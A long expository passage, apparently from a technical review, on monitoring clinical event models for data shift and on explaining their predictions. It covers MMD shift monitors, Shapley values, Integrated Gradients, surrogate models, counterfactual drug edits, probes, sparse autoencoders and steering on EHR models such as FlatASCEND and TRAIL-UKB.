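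These losses are modest compared with the best-known failure in the field. Epic developed its sepsis model on records from 2013 to 2015. At the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, the model did worse than expected and produced many false alarms, according to Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*. Local training explains much of the difference. In each of these transfer experiments, someone trained a classifier on local patients with known outcomes, which gave the system a chance to adjust to local habits. The sepsis model was a finished product without that step. Comet is closer to the sepsis model, because doctors see risks taken from its simulated timelines without a local classifier to adjust them. The results from SickKids and EHR-FM are therefore weak evidence about how Comet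 would do at a hospital outside Epic's data.

The same 2023 study was an early sign that event models might also keep performing well years after training. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained CLMBR and a classifier on Stanford patients from 2009 to 2012, then left both unchanged and tested them on admissions up to 2021. On the tasks where performance declined, CLMBR's AUROC had fallen by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a model based on counts of codes. But CLMBR also received the parents of each code, so a patient with H61.23 (impacted earwax in both ears) had H61.2 and H61 in the record too. Some of its stability may come from those broader codes rather than from its training on sequences.

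### Noticing a shift before the outcomes are known

A hospital that predicts two-year risks has to wait two years to check its predictions against outcomes, but it can compare new patients with old ones much sooner. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does this, built with records from 2010 to 2020 for 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model is a small recurrent network that predicts death in hospital within two weeks from 91 inputs. It is not an event model, but the method would work the same way for one.

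The monitor compares a reference sample of earlier patients with a sample of recent ones. Comparing raw records does not work when there are thousands of codes, because almost every full history is unique. Instead, the monitor runs both samples through a model trained on the earlier patients and keeps only the model's outputs. For an event model, an analyst could use the list of numbers that summarises each history.

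A two-sample test then asks whether both sets of outputs could have come from the same population. Subasri and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a measure of similarity between pairs of patients:

MMD² = average similarity among old patients + average similarity among new patients − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose instead that they are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To judge whether 0.18 is large, an analyst can pool all the patients, split them at random into two groups and recalculate MMD², repeating this, say, 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 0.18 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

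The last step is to repeat the test over time. Subasri and colleagues moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time, which let them date a shift as well as detect it. They had chosen this combination of model outputs and MMD after trying several others on data they had deliberately corrupted by adding noise or swapping inputs.

The monitor reacted to patients from nursing homes and to age groups under 65, but not to differences between men and women. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, in February 2015. At another hospital it detected shifts in 2015 and 2018, when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The new test thus made less difference than the changes in ordering, which fits the earlier evidence that a test order can be as informative as its result.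 The monitor detected no shift when it treated the pandemic as one long period, but April 2020 stood out in the 14-day windows.

A daily test for changes in the data with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and because the windows overlap, they will come in runs. With enough patients, the test will also detect differences that are real but too small to matter.

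Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to trigger retraining, and found this better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The size of the benefit is unclear. They report a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over the unchanged model during the pandemic, but this figure may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

A hospital can also check an event model for changes in the data without outcome labels. The record supplies the correct next token within hours or days, so the hospital can compute the training penalty, −ln(p), on this week's patients and compare it with last year's. A sudden rise for one laboratory test would suggest a change in that test. However, codes that the software skips are never scored, so the penalty can miss changes that involve them.

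### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A detected shift is only a difference between two groups of patients, and the model may perform equally well on both. Some of the Toronto shifts did hurt performance. Around both changes in test ordering, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Moving a model from community hospitals to academic ones had mixed effects. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 but PR-AUC fell by 0.26, so whether the shift counts as harmful depends on which metric is used.

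Models that predict sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury barely lost accuracy over several years at two German hospitals. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the models on earlier years and tested them on patients up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital, even during the pandemic. Most of the team worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software. They scored the predictions at the end of each stay, when the record contains far more than a doctor would have had at the start.

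The AUROC stayed stable, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. At one of the hospitals, the share of patients flagged for sepsis rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was no more common. The number of flagged patients for every real case rose from about 7 to about 10. Patients' records had grown longer over those years, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think this probably caused the extra alerts.

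They conclude that the models remained just as useful, on the strength of a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true alarms per patient − false alarms per patient × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which the system raises an alarm. For sepsis at this hospital t was 2.67%, so about 36 false alarms count the same as one missed case in the formula. Five extra false alarms per hundred patients therefore barely reduce net benefit, by only as much as a seventh of a missed case would. The nurses who answer the alarms might give false alarms more weight.

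A monitor can also miss an important shift. Suppose a hospital adopts a treatment that halves deaths from sepsis. The patients who arrive are no different, so P(x) at admission is unchanged, and a two-sample test on their histories will find nothing, however many patients it includes. If a model correctly gave a patient a 16% risk of death last year, the same prediction is now twice the true risk. No test on inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, because the change is in P(y|x) and the test doesn't use outcomes.

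The meaning of the outcome can also change. At the other German hospital, delirium codes appeared in 1.15% of all the cases in the data but in about 3% of those from 2019 to 2021. Over the same period, staff had made a large effort to recognise and treat delirium. Many earlier patients presumably had delirium that nobody coded, so Cabanillas Silva and colleagues dropped the hospital's records from before 2017. A model trained on the old codes would have learned that delirium was rare. Comparing the new patients with the old ones would not have exposed the error, and finding it required knowing what had happened on the wards.

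## Explaining one prediction from its inputs

A hospital can know that a model has become less accurate without knowing why it gave one patient a risk of 15%. A doctor could ask a chatbot for its reasons, but with an event model, an analyst has to calculate how much each event in the patient's history raised or lowered the prediction. This calculation, called attribution, produces a list of codes with a number beside each, such as "heart failure, +7 points".

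### Sharing out a risk

Suppose a model predicts a 15% risk of admission for a patient whose record contains code A (heart failure) and code B (chronic kidney disease). An analyst removes one or both codes and reruns the model. The risk is 2% with neither code, 5% with A alone and 4% with B alone. Together, the two codes add 13 percentage points.

Removing A lowers the risk by 11 points and removing B lowers it by 10, so deleting one code at a time attributes 21 points to the two codes when there are only those 13 to divide. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids this by adding the codes in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution.

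| Order | Points from A | Points from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 − 2 = 3 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| B first, then A | 15 − 4 = 11 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |

The shares now add up to 13. For a history of n codes, the share of code i is

φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here S is any set of the other codes, |S| is the number of codes in it, and f(S) is the prediction when the history contains only those codes. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the codes in S come before i.

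Alone, code A adds 3 points of risk and code B adds 2, and another 8 appear only when both are present. The Shapley value splits those 8 evenly, giving A 7 and B 6. A reader who sees only those two totals would not learn that most of the risk comes from the combination.

Twenty codes form more than a million sets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the values from a sample of those sets, which is still slow. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* that one version of SHAP would need 300 hours to explain the predicted risk of death for 137,778 patients.

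### Gradients and attention

A gradient is the rate at which a network's output changes when one of its input numbers changes slightly. Training relies on gradients, so software can compute them quickly. A code can't be half present in a record, but inside the network it is a list of numbers, and a program can scale that list gradually from zero to its full size. Integrated Gradients does this for all the codes together and averages the gradients along the way:

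attribution of input i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for i along the path

In the two-code example, suppose a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) and the risk in per cent is 2 + 3a + 2b + 8ab. The gradient for a is 3 + 8b, which averages 7 along the path, and the gradient for b is 2 + 8a, which averages 6. These averages are the same as the Shapley values. Real networks are less regular than this formula, so the two methods usually give somewhat different answers.

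Integrated Gradients needed only small changes to work on medical codes. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, applied it to BERT-LER, a model built from a data set of 75 million patients. They adapted a software package for language models by replacing word positions with event dates and sentence labels with laboratory bins. They preferred Integrated Gradients to SHAP because the number of model runs it needs doesn't grow with the length of the history. They compute one score for a laboratory test and its result together, so a high score for troponin doesn't show whether the model relied on the result or on the fact that a doctor had ordered the test.

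Attention weights are even quicker to obtain, since the network computes them anyway. They set how much information each token passes to another token in a given layer. A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a token was important to the prediction, because later layers may ignore the information it passed on. The weight also doesn't show whether the token raised or lowered the risk. After the first layer, each token's list of numbers also includes information from other tokens, so a weight no longer reflects that token alone. Gradient-weighted attention addresses some of these problems because it counts each weight only to the extent that changing it would change the prediction.

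All these methods work best on a model that outputs a risk directly. If a program instead estimates the risk by counting simulated timelines, the random draws block the gradients, and Shapley values need a new batch of timelines for every set of codes. With 60 timelines per batch, the difference between two risks near 15% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, almost as much as code A's entire share. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 2,550 timelines per batch. An analyst can explain the probability of a single next token with less computation, but that is a narrower question than why the two-year risk is 15%.

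### Explaining a copy of the model

*X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a copy of CLMBR, Stanford's next-code predictor, rather than to CLMBR itself. At the end of the day of admission, CLMBR predicted whether a patient would stay at least a week and whether they would move to intensive care. The data were about 5,000 records per task from EHRSHOT.

Huang and colleagues recorded CLMBR's probabilities and its yes-or-no answers, then trained a much smaller transformer, called a surrogate, to give the same answers from the same histories. They ran SHAP on the surrogate to find the most influential events and counted how many were on a list of predictors that earlier medical research had validated. For intensive care, the list consisted mainly of vital signs from an early-warning score, and for long stays it also included diagnoses and codes for frailty.

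For long stays, 31% of the influential events (2,257 of 7,296) were on the list, and for intensive care, 27% were (1,985 of 7,305). Heart rate was the most frequent influential code in both tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the explanations fit clinical knowledge well, but they don't report what share of randomly picked events would be on the list. Hospital staff record heart rate and blood pressure many times a day, so a random pick would also contain many of these readings. If 30% of randomly picked events were on the list, the result for long stays would be close to chance.

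The surrogate may also be a poor copy of CLMBR. For long stays, its precision was 0.41 and its recall was 0.60. If these figures measure agreement with CLMBR's predictions, which the surrogate was trained to reproduce, then CLMBR didn't predict a long stay in more than half of the cases where the surrogate did. On the same reading, the surrogate reproduced only a quarter of CLMBR's positive predictions for intensive care. If the figures instead measure agreement with patients' actual outcomes, they don't show how similar the two models are. Huang and colleagues list the mismatch between the models as a limitation.

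CLMBR's parameters are public, so an analyst could have computed gradients on it directly. A surrogate makes more sense when a vendor lets an evaluator see only a model's inputs and outputs. The evaluator should then report how often the surrogate and the original model agree before using the surrogate to explain any predictions.

### Testing faithfulness

Comparing an explanation with the list of validated predictors measures how plausible it is, not how faithful it is to the model. One test of faithfulness is whether the attributions add up to the prediction. Another is whether replacing the top-ranked inputs changes the prediction more than replacing random ones.

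Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, ran both tests on a model that uses data from a patient's first six hours in intensive care to predict death within 30 days. They used MIMIC-IV and computed SHAP values on the trained network itself. The model takes a table of 1,827 numbers, such as the mean respiratory rate, instead of a sequence of events, but both tests would suit an event model.

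For 2,000 patients, they compared the sum of the attributions with the gap between the patient's prediction and the average prediction for a reference group. The correlation was between 0.946 and 0.966 across five trained copies of the network, but the sums were off by an average of 28% to 35% of the gap. For a patient 12 points above the reference group, that would be an error of about 4 points. Four times as much sampling roughly halved the average error. A correct sum doesn't show that the points are divided correctly among the inputs, because giving all 13 points to heart failure in the two-code example would also produce the right sum.

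For the other test, Ismukhamedova and colleagues replaced the inputs with the highest attributions by their average values. This changed the predictions 38.6 times as much as replacing an equal number of random inputs. When they replaced 100 inputs, the ratio was 6.45, presumably because a hundred random inputs include more that matter. This is good evidence that SHAP had found inputs the network uses. But they judged the explanations for single patients too noisy to publish and reported only averages, whereas a doctor treating a patient wants an explanation of that patient's prediction.

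The averages were still useful for oversight. In the version of the model without ECGs or radiology reports, a count of how often staff had recorded the patient's temperature was among the twelve highest-ranked inputs. Ismukhamedova and colleagues then fitted a simple model to such counts alone, without the measured values. Its AUROC was 0.790, about the same as that of SAPS-II, a standard severity score. A model that relies on these counts could be less accurate at a hospital that measures patients on a different schedule.

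Some attribution methods fail the replacement test. Fan and colleagues compared six of them with random rankings on MIMIC-IV, using three networks and three tasks. A method scores well if removing its top-ranked inputs changes the prediction a lot and removing its bottom-ranked inputs changes it little. Integrated Gradients and SHAP beat the random ranking in all nine combinations of network and task, and gradient-weighted attention beat it in the six where the network had attention. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one patient, and DeepLIFT, a faster method related to Integrated Gradients, each lost to the random ranking in three of the nine. GIM, a method designed for language models, lost in two.

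Gradient-weighted attention also beat Integrated Gradients in four of six combinations and was about 15 times faster. The evidence against raw attention weights is less clear than the theory suggests. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports one comparison, on an older version of MIMIC, in which replacing the inputs ranked highest by raw attention lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.100, compared with 0.086 for Integrated Gradients.

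The replacement test measures the size of an effect and can miss errors in its direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined SHAP scores for components inside a network, not for its inputs. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with how much each component mattered, but the tests detected no relation between the scores and whether a component raised or lowered the output.

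### Histories that no patient has

Removing E11 from the record of the invented patient with diabetes would leave a high blood sugar result and a prescription for metformin, with no diagnosis to explain them. In Comet's tokens it would also leave a stray "9", the second half of the diagnosis. The model still returns a risk, but it never learned from histories like this one, so the risk may be an accident of training. Shapley values depend on huge numbers of such incomplete histories. The usual baseline for Integrated Gradients is a history made entirely of zeros, which doesn't represent a patient.

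This can change the answer a lot. Suppose that nobody in the training data has code A without code B, and that a second model differs from the first only in predicting a 12% risk for A alone instead of 5%. The two models agree on every patient in the training data, but the Shapley values are 7 for A and 6 for B in the first model, and 10.5 and 2.5 in the second.

Some researchers would reply that attribution describes the model, including how it responds to strange inputs. That is fair when an engineer is looking for bugs, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why this patient, with her real history, got a prediction of 15%.

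A more practical reply is to replace an input with values from real patients instead of deleting it, but the result depends on which patients are used. Ismukhamedova and colleagues compared each patient with 500 others, most of whom had no ECG in the first six hours. The highest-ranked ECG input, a printed statement of normal rhythm, came 106th of 1,827. It came 13th when they explained predictions only for patients with an ECG, and second when the comparison patients also had one. The matched comparison creates fewer impossible patients, but it can no longer show whether having an ECG at all affected the risk.

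An analyst can also remove related inputs together, such as the diabetes code, the blood sugar tests and the metformin. The remaining history could plausibly belong to another patient, but the result is one number for the whole group. Retraining the model without the suspect inputs avoids implausible histories. This suits a small model but would be very expensive for Comet, and it produces a different model from the one that made the prediction.

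### Adding a drug or a diagnosis

An analyst can also edit a history to check whether the forecast moves in the direction doctors expect. For example, adding chronic kidney disease should raise the simulated creatinine.

Sainsbury and colleagues tested drugs in this way on FlatASCEND, usually with 500 MIMIC-IV patients per comparison. They cut each history just before the patient first received the drug, added the drug to one copy and an alternative to the other, and simulated at least 200 timelines from each copy, blocking other drugs of the same class as they ran. They compared either the average laboratory result, on a scale of five bins, or the share of timelines that ended in death.

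They counted each patient once, no matter how many timelines they ran for that patient. In an earlier analysis of 200 patients that treated every timeline as a separate observation, the effect of warfarin had a p-value below 0.0001. Counting each patient once raised the p-value to 0.72.

| Drug added | Simulated effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Blood clots more slowly | Correct |
| Steroid | Glucose rises | Correct |
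| Diuretic | Potassium falls | Correct |
| Furosemide instead of spironolactone | Potassium falls | Correct |
| Drug to raise blood pressure | More deaths | Reflects who receives the drug |
| Statin in sepsis | Very slightly fewer deaths | Close to a trial that found no benefit |
| Insulin | Glucose rises | Wrong |
| Any anticoagulant | Blood clots slightly faster (could be chance) | Wrong |
| Steroid in sepsis | More deaths | Wrong |
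| Statin | Glucose rises slightly | Wrong, since they expected no effect |

Getting four out of ten directions right is weak evidence that the model has learned about drugs, because randomly guessing "up" or "down" would be right about half the time.

The insulin result may be a good prediction even though it is wrong about what insulin does. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have high blood sugar, and that 80 of these and 20 of the others receive insulin. Insulin lowers the chance of a high reading the next day from 80% to 50% for patients with high blood sugar, and from 10% to 5% for the others. Even so, 41% of patients on insulin have a high reading the next day, compared with about 12% of the rest. A model that predicts higher blood sugar after an insulin order is therefore right about the patients in its data.

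FlatASCEND receives earlier glucose results, which should help it separate the two groups. But its top glucose bin covers everything from moderately high to dangerous, and the record leaves out much of what the doctor noticed. An insulin order therefore adds the information that someone thought the patient needed insulin. When an analyst inserts the order artificially, the model still predicts as if a doctor had made that decision.

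The standard for passing therefore depends on the use. To forecast next week's glucose results, a hospital should compare the simulation with patients who actually received insulin. A hospital choosing between treatments needs the simulation to agree with randomised trials, and the insulin result alone is a good reason not to use FlatASCEND for that purpose. The edits can also create unlikely histories, as deletions can. Sainsbury and colleagues acknowledge that blocking a whole class of drugs may make one copy of a history less plausible than the other.

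### Similar patients as the explanation

Doctors often justify a judgement by recalling patients like the one in front of them. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (Zheng, 2026) proposes that a model should similarly return a group of similar past patients and their outcomes. In Zheng's example, which uses invented figures, a doctor sees that 78% of 412 similar patients developed a kidney injury within 48 hours.

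An added component would sort patients into clinically recognisable groups, such as older people with pneumonia. Training would pull the internal representations of similar patients together and push apart those of patients who look alike but have different outcomes. For a new patient, the software would find the nearest past patients, identify their group and report its size and outcome rate. If the group was too small, the software would refer the case to the doctor. The doctor could also narrow the group, for instance to people with at least stage 3 kidney disease, and get a new rate without rerunning the network.

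This avoids impossible histories, because every patient in the group is real. The doctor can also ask about the group, such as how many of the 412 were taking drugs that harm the kidneys. The group explains the model's prediction if the risk is simply the group's outcome rate. If a separate part of the network computes the risk shown beside the group, that risk could differ from the group's outcome rate, and the group would not show why.

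Zheng presents the proposal as a framework and lists five hypotheses for others to test. One is that predictions are less well calibrated for patients with few close matches. Another is that changes in the mix of groups give earlier warning of dataset shift than falling scores do. The most important here is that doctors who see a group of similar patients decide better, and know better when to seek help, than doctors who see only a score. Zheng suggests a randomised study to test this last hypothesis. The extra work is more certain than the benefits, since a hospital would have to keep a searchable store of patient records, protect it and have clinicians review the groups regularly.

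The outcome rate also reflects how doctors treated those patients, so it doesn't predict what a different treatment would do. Faults in the records also carry over to the groups. If a patient's hospital stays are missing from UK Biobank, the most similar participants may well be people whose stays are missing too. Few of them will have a code for septicaemia, so the group will appear to confirm Delphi-2M's low estimate. Zheng would filter out faulty records before training, but concedes that the filter catches unusual records but misses those that a biased process has made look normal.

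## Looking inside the model

Attribution divides a prediction among the codes in a patient's record, but it doesn't show what the network computes between reading the codes and making the prediction. An analyst with direct access to the network can examine those computations too. After each layer, every token has an updated list of numbers, which researchers call its internal state. In FlatASCEND, the event model whose simulated drug effects were often wrong, a state has 384 numbers, and none of them has a name or an obvious meaning.

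### Probes

A linear probe, the simple classifier that predicts outcomes from a frozen event model, can also recover other things from a state h, such as whether the patient smokes or a private fact missing from the record:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₃₈₄h₃₈₄ + b

The probe learns the weights w and the constant b from patients whose smoking status is known. If the score then separates smokers from non-smokers among new patients, the state contains information about smoking.

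A probe may find information that the network doesn't use and didn't learn in training. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for methods that examine language models, probes were right 94% of the time on a trained model and 84% of the time on a copy with random parameters. The random copy had learned nothing, but its states still depended on the words that went in. In the same way, an event model's state after a metformin order would help to identify people with diabetes even if nobody had trained the network. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained copy.

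### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches a model's internal states for recurring patterns without an analyst having to specify them first, as a probe requires. These patterns are hard to find by examining the numbers in a state one at a time, because each number usually helps to represent several unrelated things. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of a model that represents a protein with 480 numbers. An SAE spreads the same information over about 20,000 numbers, so each can represent fewer things.

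The SAE is a second, smaller network, and the original network stays frozen while it trains. Its encoder turns a state h into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximate state ĥ:

z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. Sainsbury and colleagues gave their SAEs for FlatASCEND 3,072 features each. The encoder computes a score for every feature, and the sparsity rule, TopK, keeps the 16 highest and sets the rest to zero. Each feature's direction is its column of 384 numbers in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

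Suppose a state has only two numbers, (2.0, 1.1), and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), but may keep only one. If the scores measure how well each direction fits the state, they are 2.0, 1.1 and 2.26. Keeping the feature with the highest score gives 2.26 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.81, 1.36), with a squared error of 0.10. Keeping the feature with direction (1, 0) would give a squared error of 1.21.

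Other SAEs use a different sparsity rule. In TRAIL-UKB, Antal and colleagues gave each feature its own learned threshold and kept every feature whose score exceeded it, so the number of active features varies from token to token.

None of this involves language, because the SAE receives only lists of numbers. But it outputs only a feature number and an activation, so to name a feature, an analyst needs evidence about when it is active and how it affects predictions.

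### From single codes to thirty

Sainsbury and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at ten points in FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters. They used MIMIC-IV and INSPECT, a set of records from about 19,000 outpatients. The table shows how the features for INSPECT change between the input and layer 6.

| | Layer 0 (input) | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
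| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variance of the states that the SAE reproduces | Almost 100% | 84.8% |

At layer 0, attention has not yet added information from other tokens, so one would expect features that detect single tokens. By layer 6, the average feature is active on about 30 of the 220 token types in the vocabulary.

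Sainsbury and colleagues call the layer-6 features clinical concepts, and some appear to fit that description. In MIMIC-IV, one is active on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, a combination doctors give to sedated patients on ventilators. Another is most active on high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also on high white-cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. But these examples came from features that the researchers had picked for being concentrated in few categories. For layer 6 as a whole, they report that 92% of the INSPECT features had more than half of their activations in one category. A category can be as broad as all laboratory tests, so this is weak evidence that a typical feature stands for one medical idea.

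They also tested how much predictive information the features retain. They averaged the feature activations over each patient's tokens, trained a probe on these averages to predict death, and compared it with a probe on the full states and a classifier that used only token counts. The table gives the AUROC with and without outcome leakage.

| Data | Part of the record used | Features | Full state | Token counts |
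|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV | Whole record (leaky) | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU | Whole record (leaky) | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT | First year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| INSPECT | Whole record (leaky) | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 |

With the whole record, the features predicted best on all three data sets. An evaluator who ran only that test would have concluded that the more readable version of the model also predicts better. In the safer tests, the full state predicted best every time, and the features did worse than token counts on MIMIC-IV and INSPECT. The INSPECT result is based on only 41 deaths.

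The sparsity rule may explain the reversal. A comfort-care order near the end of a stay probably produces a few large activations, which TopK keeps. Early signs of decline may be spread over many small activations, which it discards. Sainsbury and colleagues give a similar explanation for why features were much worse than full states at predicting how long patients stay. The drop from 0.914 to 0.836 means that an overseer who checks only the features will miss part of what the model's states contain about the risk of death.

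### The company a code keeps

An analyst who studies a language model can read the passages that activate a feature. If they are all polite refusals, the analyst will probably notice, even though no single word appears in all of them. For an event model, the analyst has only lists of codes, and each code tends to appear with certain others. For example, people with acid reflux often have gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, so a feature that detects reflux alone will be active for many patients who have both. An analyst who sees their records could wrongly name the feature "reflux with gastritis". *INTERVenE* (2026), which applied a related method to a model of hospital events, acknowledges that its feature names come from the input tokens and not from an established clinical interpretation.

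Antal and colleagues designed TRAIL-UKB around this problem. They trained a model inspired by Delphi-2M on 5.1 million diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants. It has 2.2 million parameters and two layers, and it learns to fill in hidden diagnoses from the codes before and after them. Their SAEs found 7,712 features that were active at least once. For each feature, they compared how often a context accompanied it with how often that context usually accompanies the same codes:

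observed share = activation on events with the context ÷ activation on all events

expected share = sum over codes of (share of the feature's activation on the code × usual frequency of the context with that code)

Suppose 80% of a feature's activation falls on reflux and 20% on hiatus hernia, and gastritis appears in the records of 30% of people with reflux and 20% of people with a hernia. The expected share with gastritis is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 28%. The codes alone would explain an observed share of 29%, even if only 8% of all participants had gastritis. An observed share of 90% would mean that the feature separates reflux patients with gastritis from other reflux patients.

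The atlas contains a feature much like this. Reflux codes account for 98.6% of its activation. Patients who also have a code for gastritis or duodenitis account for 99.6%, against an expected 31.2%. Other features are active on appendicitis before about age 30 and on asthma in spring.

The comparison also helps identify recording artefacts. The feature for 1 July, which UK Biobank uses as a stand-in date, has 98.6% of its activation on self-reported diagnoses. In the second layer, the best short description of some features was the source of the diagnosis, such as GP records, although the source was never an input to the model. The model must have inferred it from codes and dates, much as Delphi-2M did.

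An unexpected context can still have more than one explanation. Doctors often confirm gastritis by looking into the stomach with a camera, so the reflux feature might instead separate patients who had this examination from those who did not. We can't tell from the diagnosis codes whether it does, and Antal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not remove every kind of confounding.

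### Editing records and steering

A stronger test is to change a record and see whether the feature responds. Antal and colleagues added an earlier gastritis code to 128 records with reflux where the feature had been inactive, which activated it in 98.4% of them. In another 128 records, they deleted any earlier gastritis code. Only 42 records had one, and the feature switched off in 41 of those. It stayed active in 68% of the full set because most records had no such code to delete. Moving events from 1 July to 15 June completely removed the date feature's activation, and moving other events to 1 July activated the feature 90.6% of the time.

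These edits show what activates a feature. To learn how it affects predictions, an analyst can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction d to a state and letting the remaining layers run:

h′ = h + αd

Antal and colleagues added and subtracted the directions for the asthma, reflux and appendicitis features at positions where they had hidden the diagnosis. Adding a direction raised the model's score for the matching diagnosis, and subtracting it lowered the score. But adding it also raised that score where the hidden diagnosis was something else, so the effect was not specific to the right patients. All three features were inactive at the hidden positions beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that the directions can influence predictions, but not how much the model relies on them in ordinary use.

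Removing features is a more direct test of reliance, and Sainsbury and colleagues tried it on FlatASCEND's best drug result, that warfarin slows blood clotting. They set the features for slow clotting to zero and repeated the simulation. Normally this means replacing h with the SAE's approximation, which adds errors of its own. In three of four experiments they avoided most of these errors by changing the state only by the difference that the removal made:

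h′ = h + (decoder output without the features − decoder output with them)

This reduced the noise about 86-fold, but the results were still inconclusive. In three of the four experiments, the change was 1.8 to 3.1 times as large as the average change from removing random features, though never clearly outside the random range. In one of those three, removing the features strengthened the warfarin effect, when it should have weakened it. The experiments used 200 patients, which may be too few.

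### Whether a second run finds the same features

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run on the same model can produce different features. A second audit team may therefore be unable to find a feature that the first team reported. Sainsbury and colleagues found that 21% of FlatASCEND's features recurred, and Antal and colleagues found 53% for TRAIL-UKB, but the two figures measure different things.

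| | FlatASCEND, 21% | TRAIL-UKB, 53% |
|---|---|---|
| A feature counts if it appears in | All three runs | At least two of three runs |
| Two features match if | Their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 | A combined score for direction, activation, codes, context and rules is at least 0.7 |
| Features included | Layer 6 | Both layers, if active at least 100 times |

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. When Antal and colleagues required a match in all three runs, their figure was 36.8%. Counting each group of matching features once, instead of counting every copy, lowered their figure from 53% to 29.9%. Depth also matters, since 42.3% of features recurred at FlatASCEND's input layer and TRAIL-UKB's model has only two layers. The two studies therefore give little reason to think that one model's features are more than twice as stable as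 the other's.

Results for language models vary just as widely. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that runs on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that FlatASCEND's lower figure reflects its smaller size, but size can't be the whole explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, which is far smaller than Llama 3 8B, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

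Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features matter less. Removing them hardly affected GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features clearly worsened them. The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the state space, but divided it along different directions. An analyst could therefore train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. In medicine, this could discard rare patterns that may matter a great deal to a hospital, because the unstable features tended to be the rarely active ones.

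An SAE can reconstruct a model's states accurately without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial states made from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic test, three of the four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. TRAIL-UKB's SAEs reproduce more than 99.7% of the variance and leave the model's top prediction unchanged at about 98% of positions. They therefore summarise the states well, but other sets of features might do so equally well.

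### Labels from a language model

The 7,712 features were too many to study by hand, so Antal and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, draft a description of each from a summary of its codes and contexts. Separately, a program searched for a short rule that predicted when each feature was active, such as "the code is reflux and the patient has gastritis". On held-out participants, the rules had a median score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance.

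The rules' median score rose with the language model's confidence in its description, from 0.56 for "plausible but uncertain" to 1.00 for the most confident group. An analyst can use this confidence to decide which features to review first. But the best rules belonged to features that mostly detect a single diagnosis, and those features hardly need a description. For features that depend on the timing of other diagnoses, the median score was 0.32. Antal and colleagues did not test whether the descriptions help clinicians.

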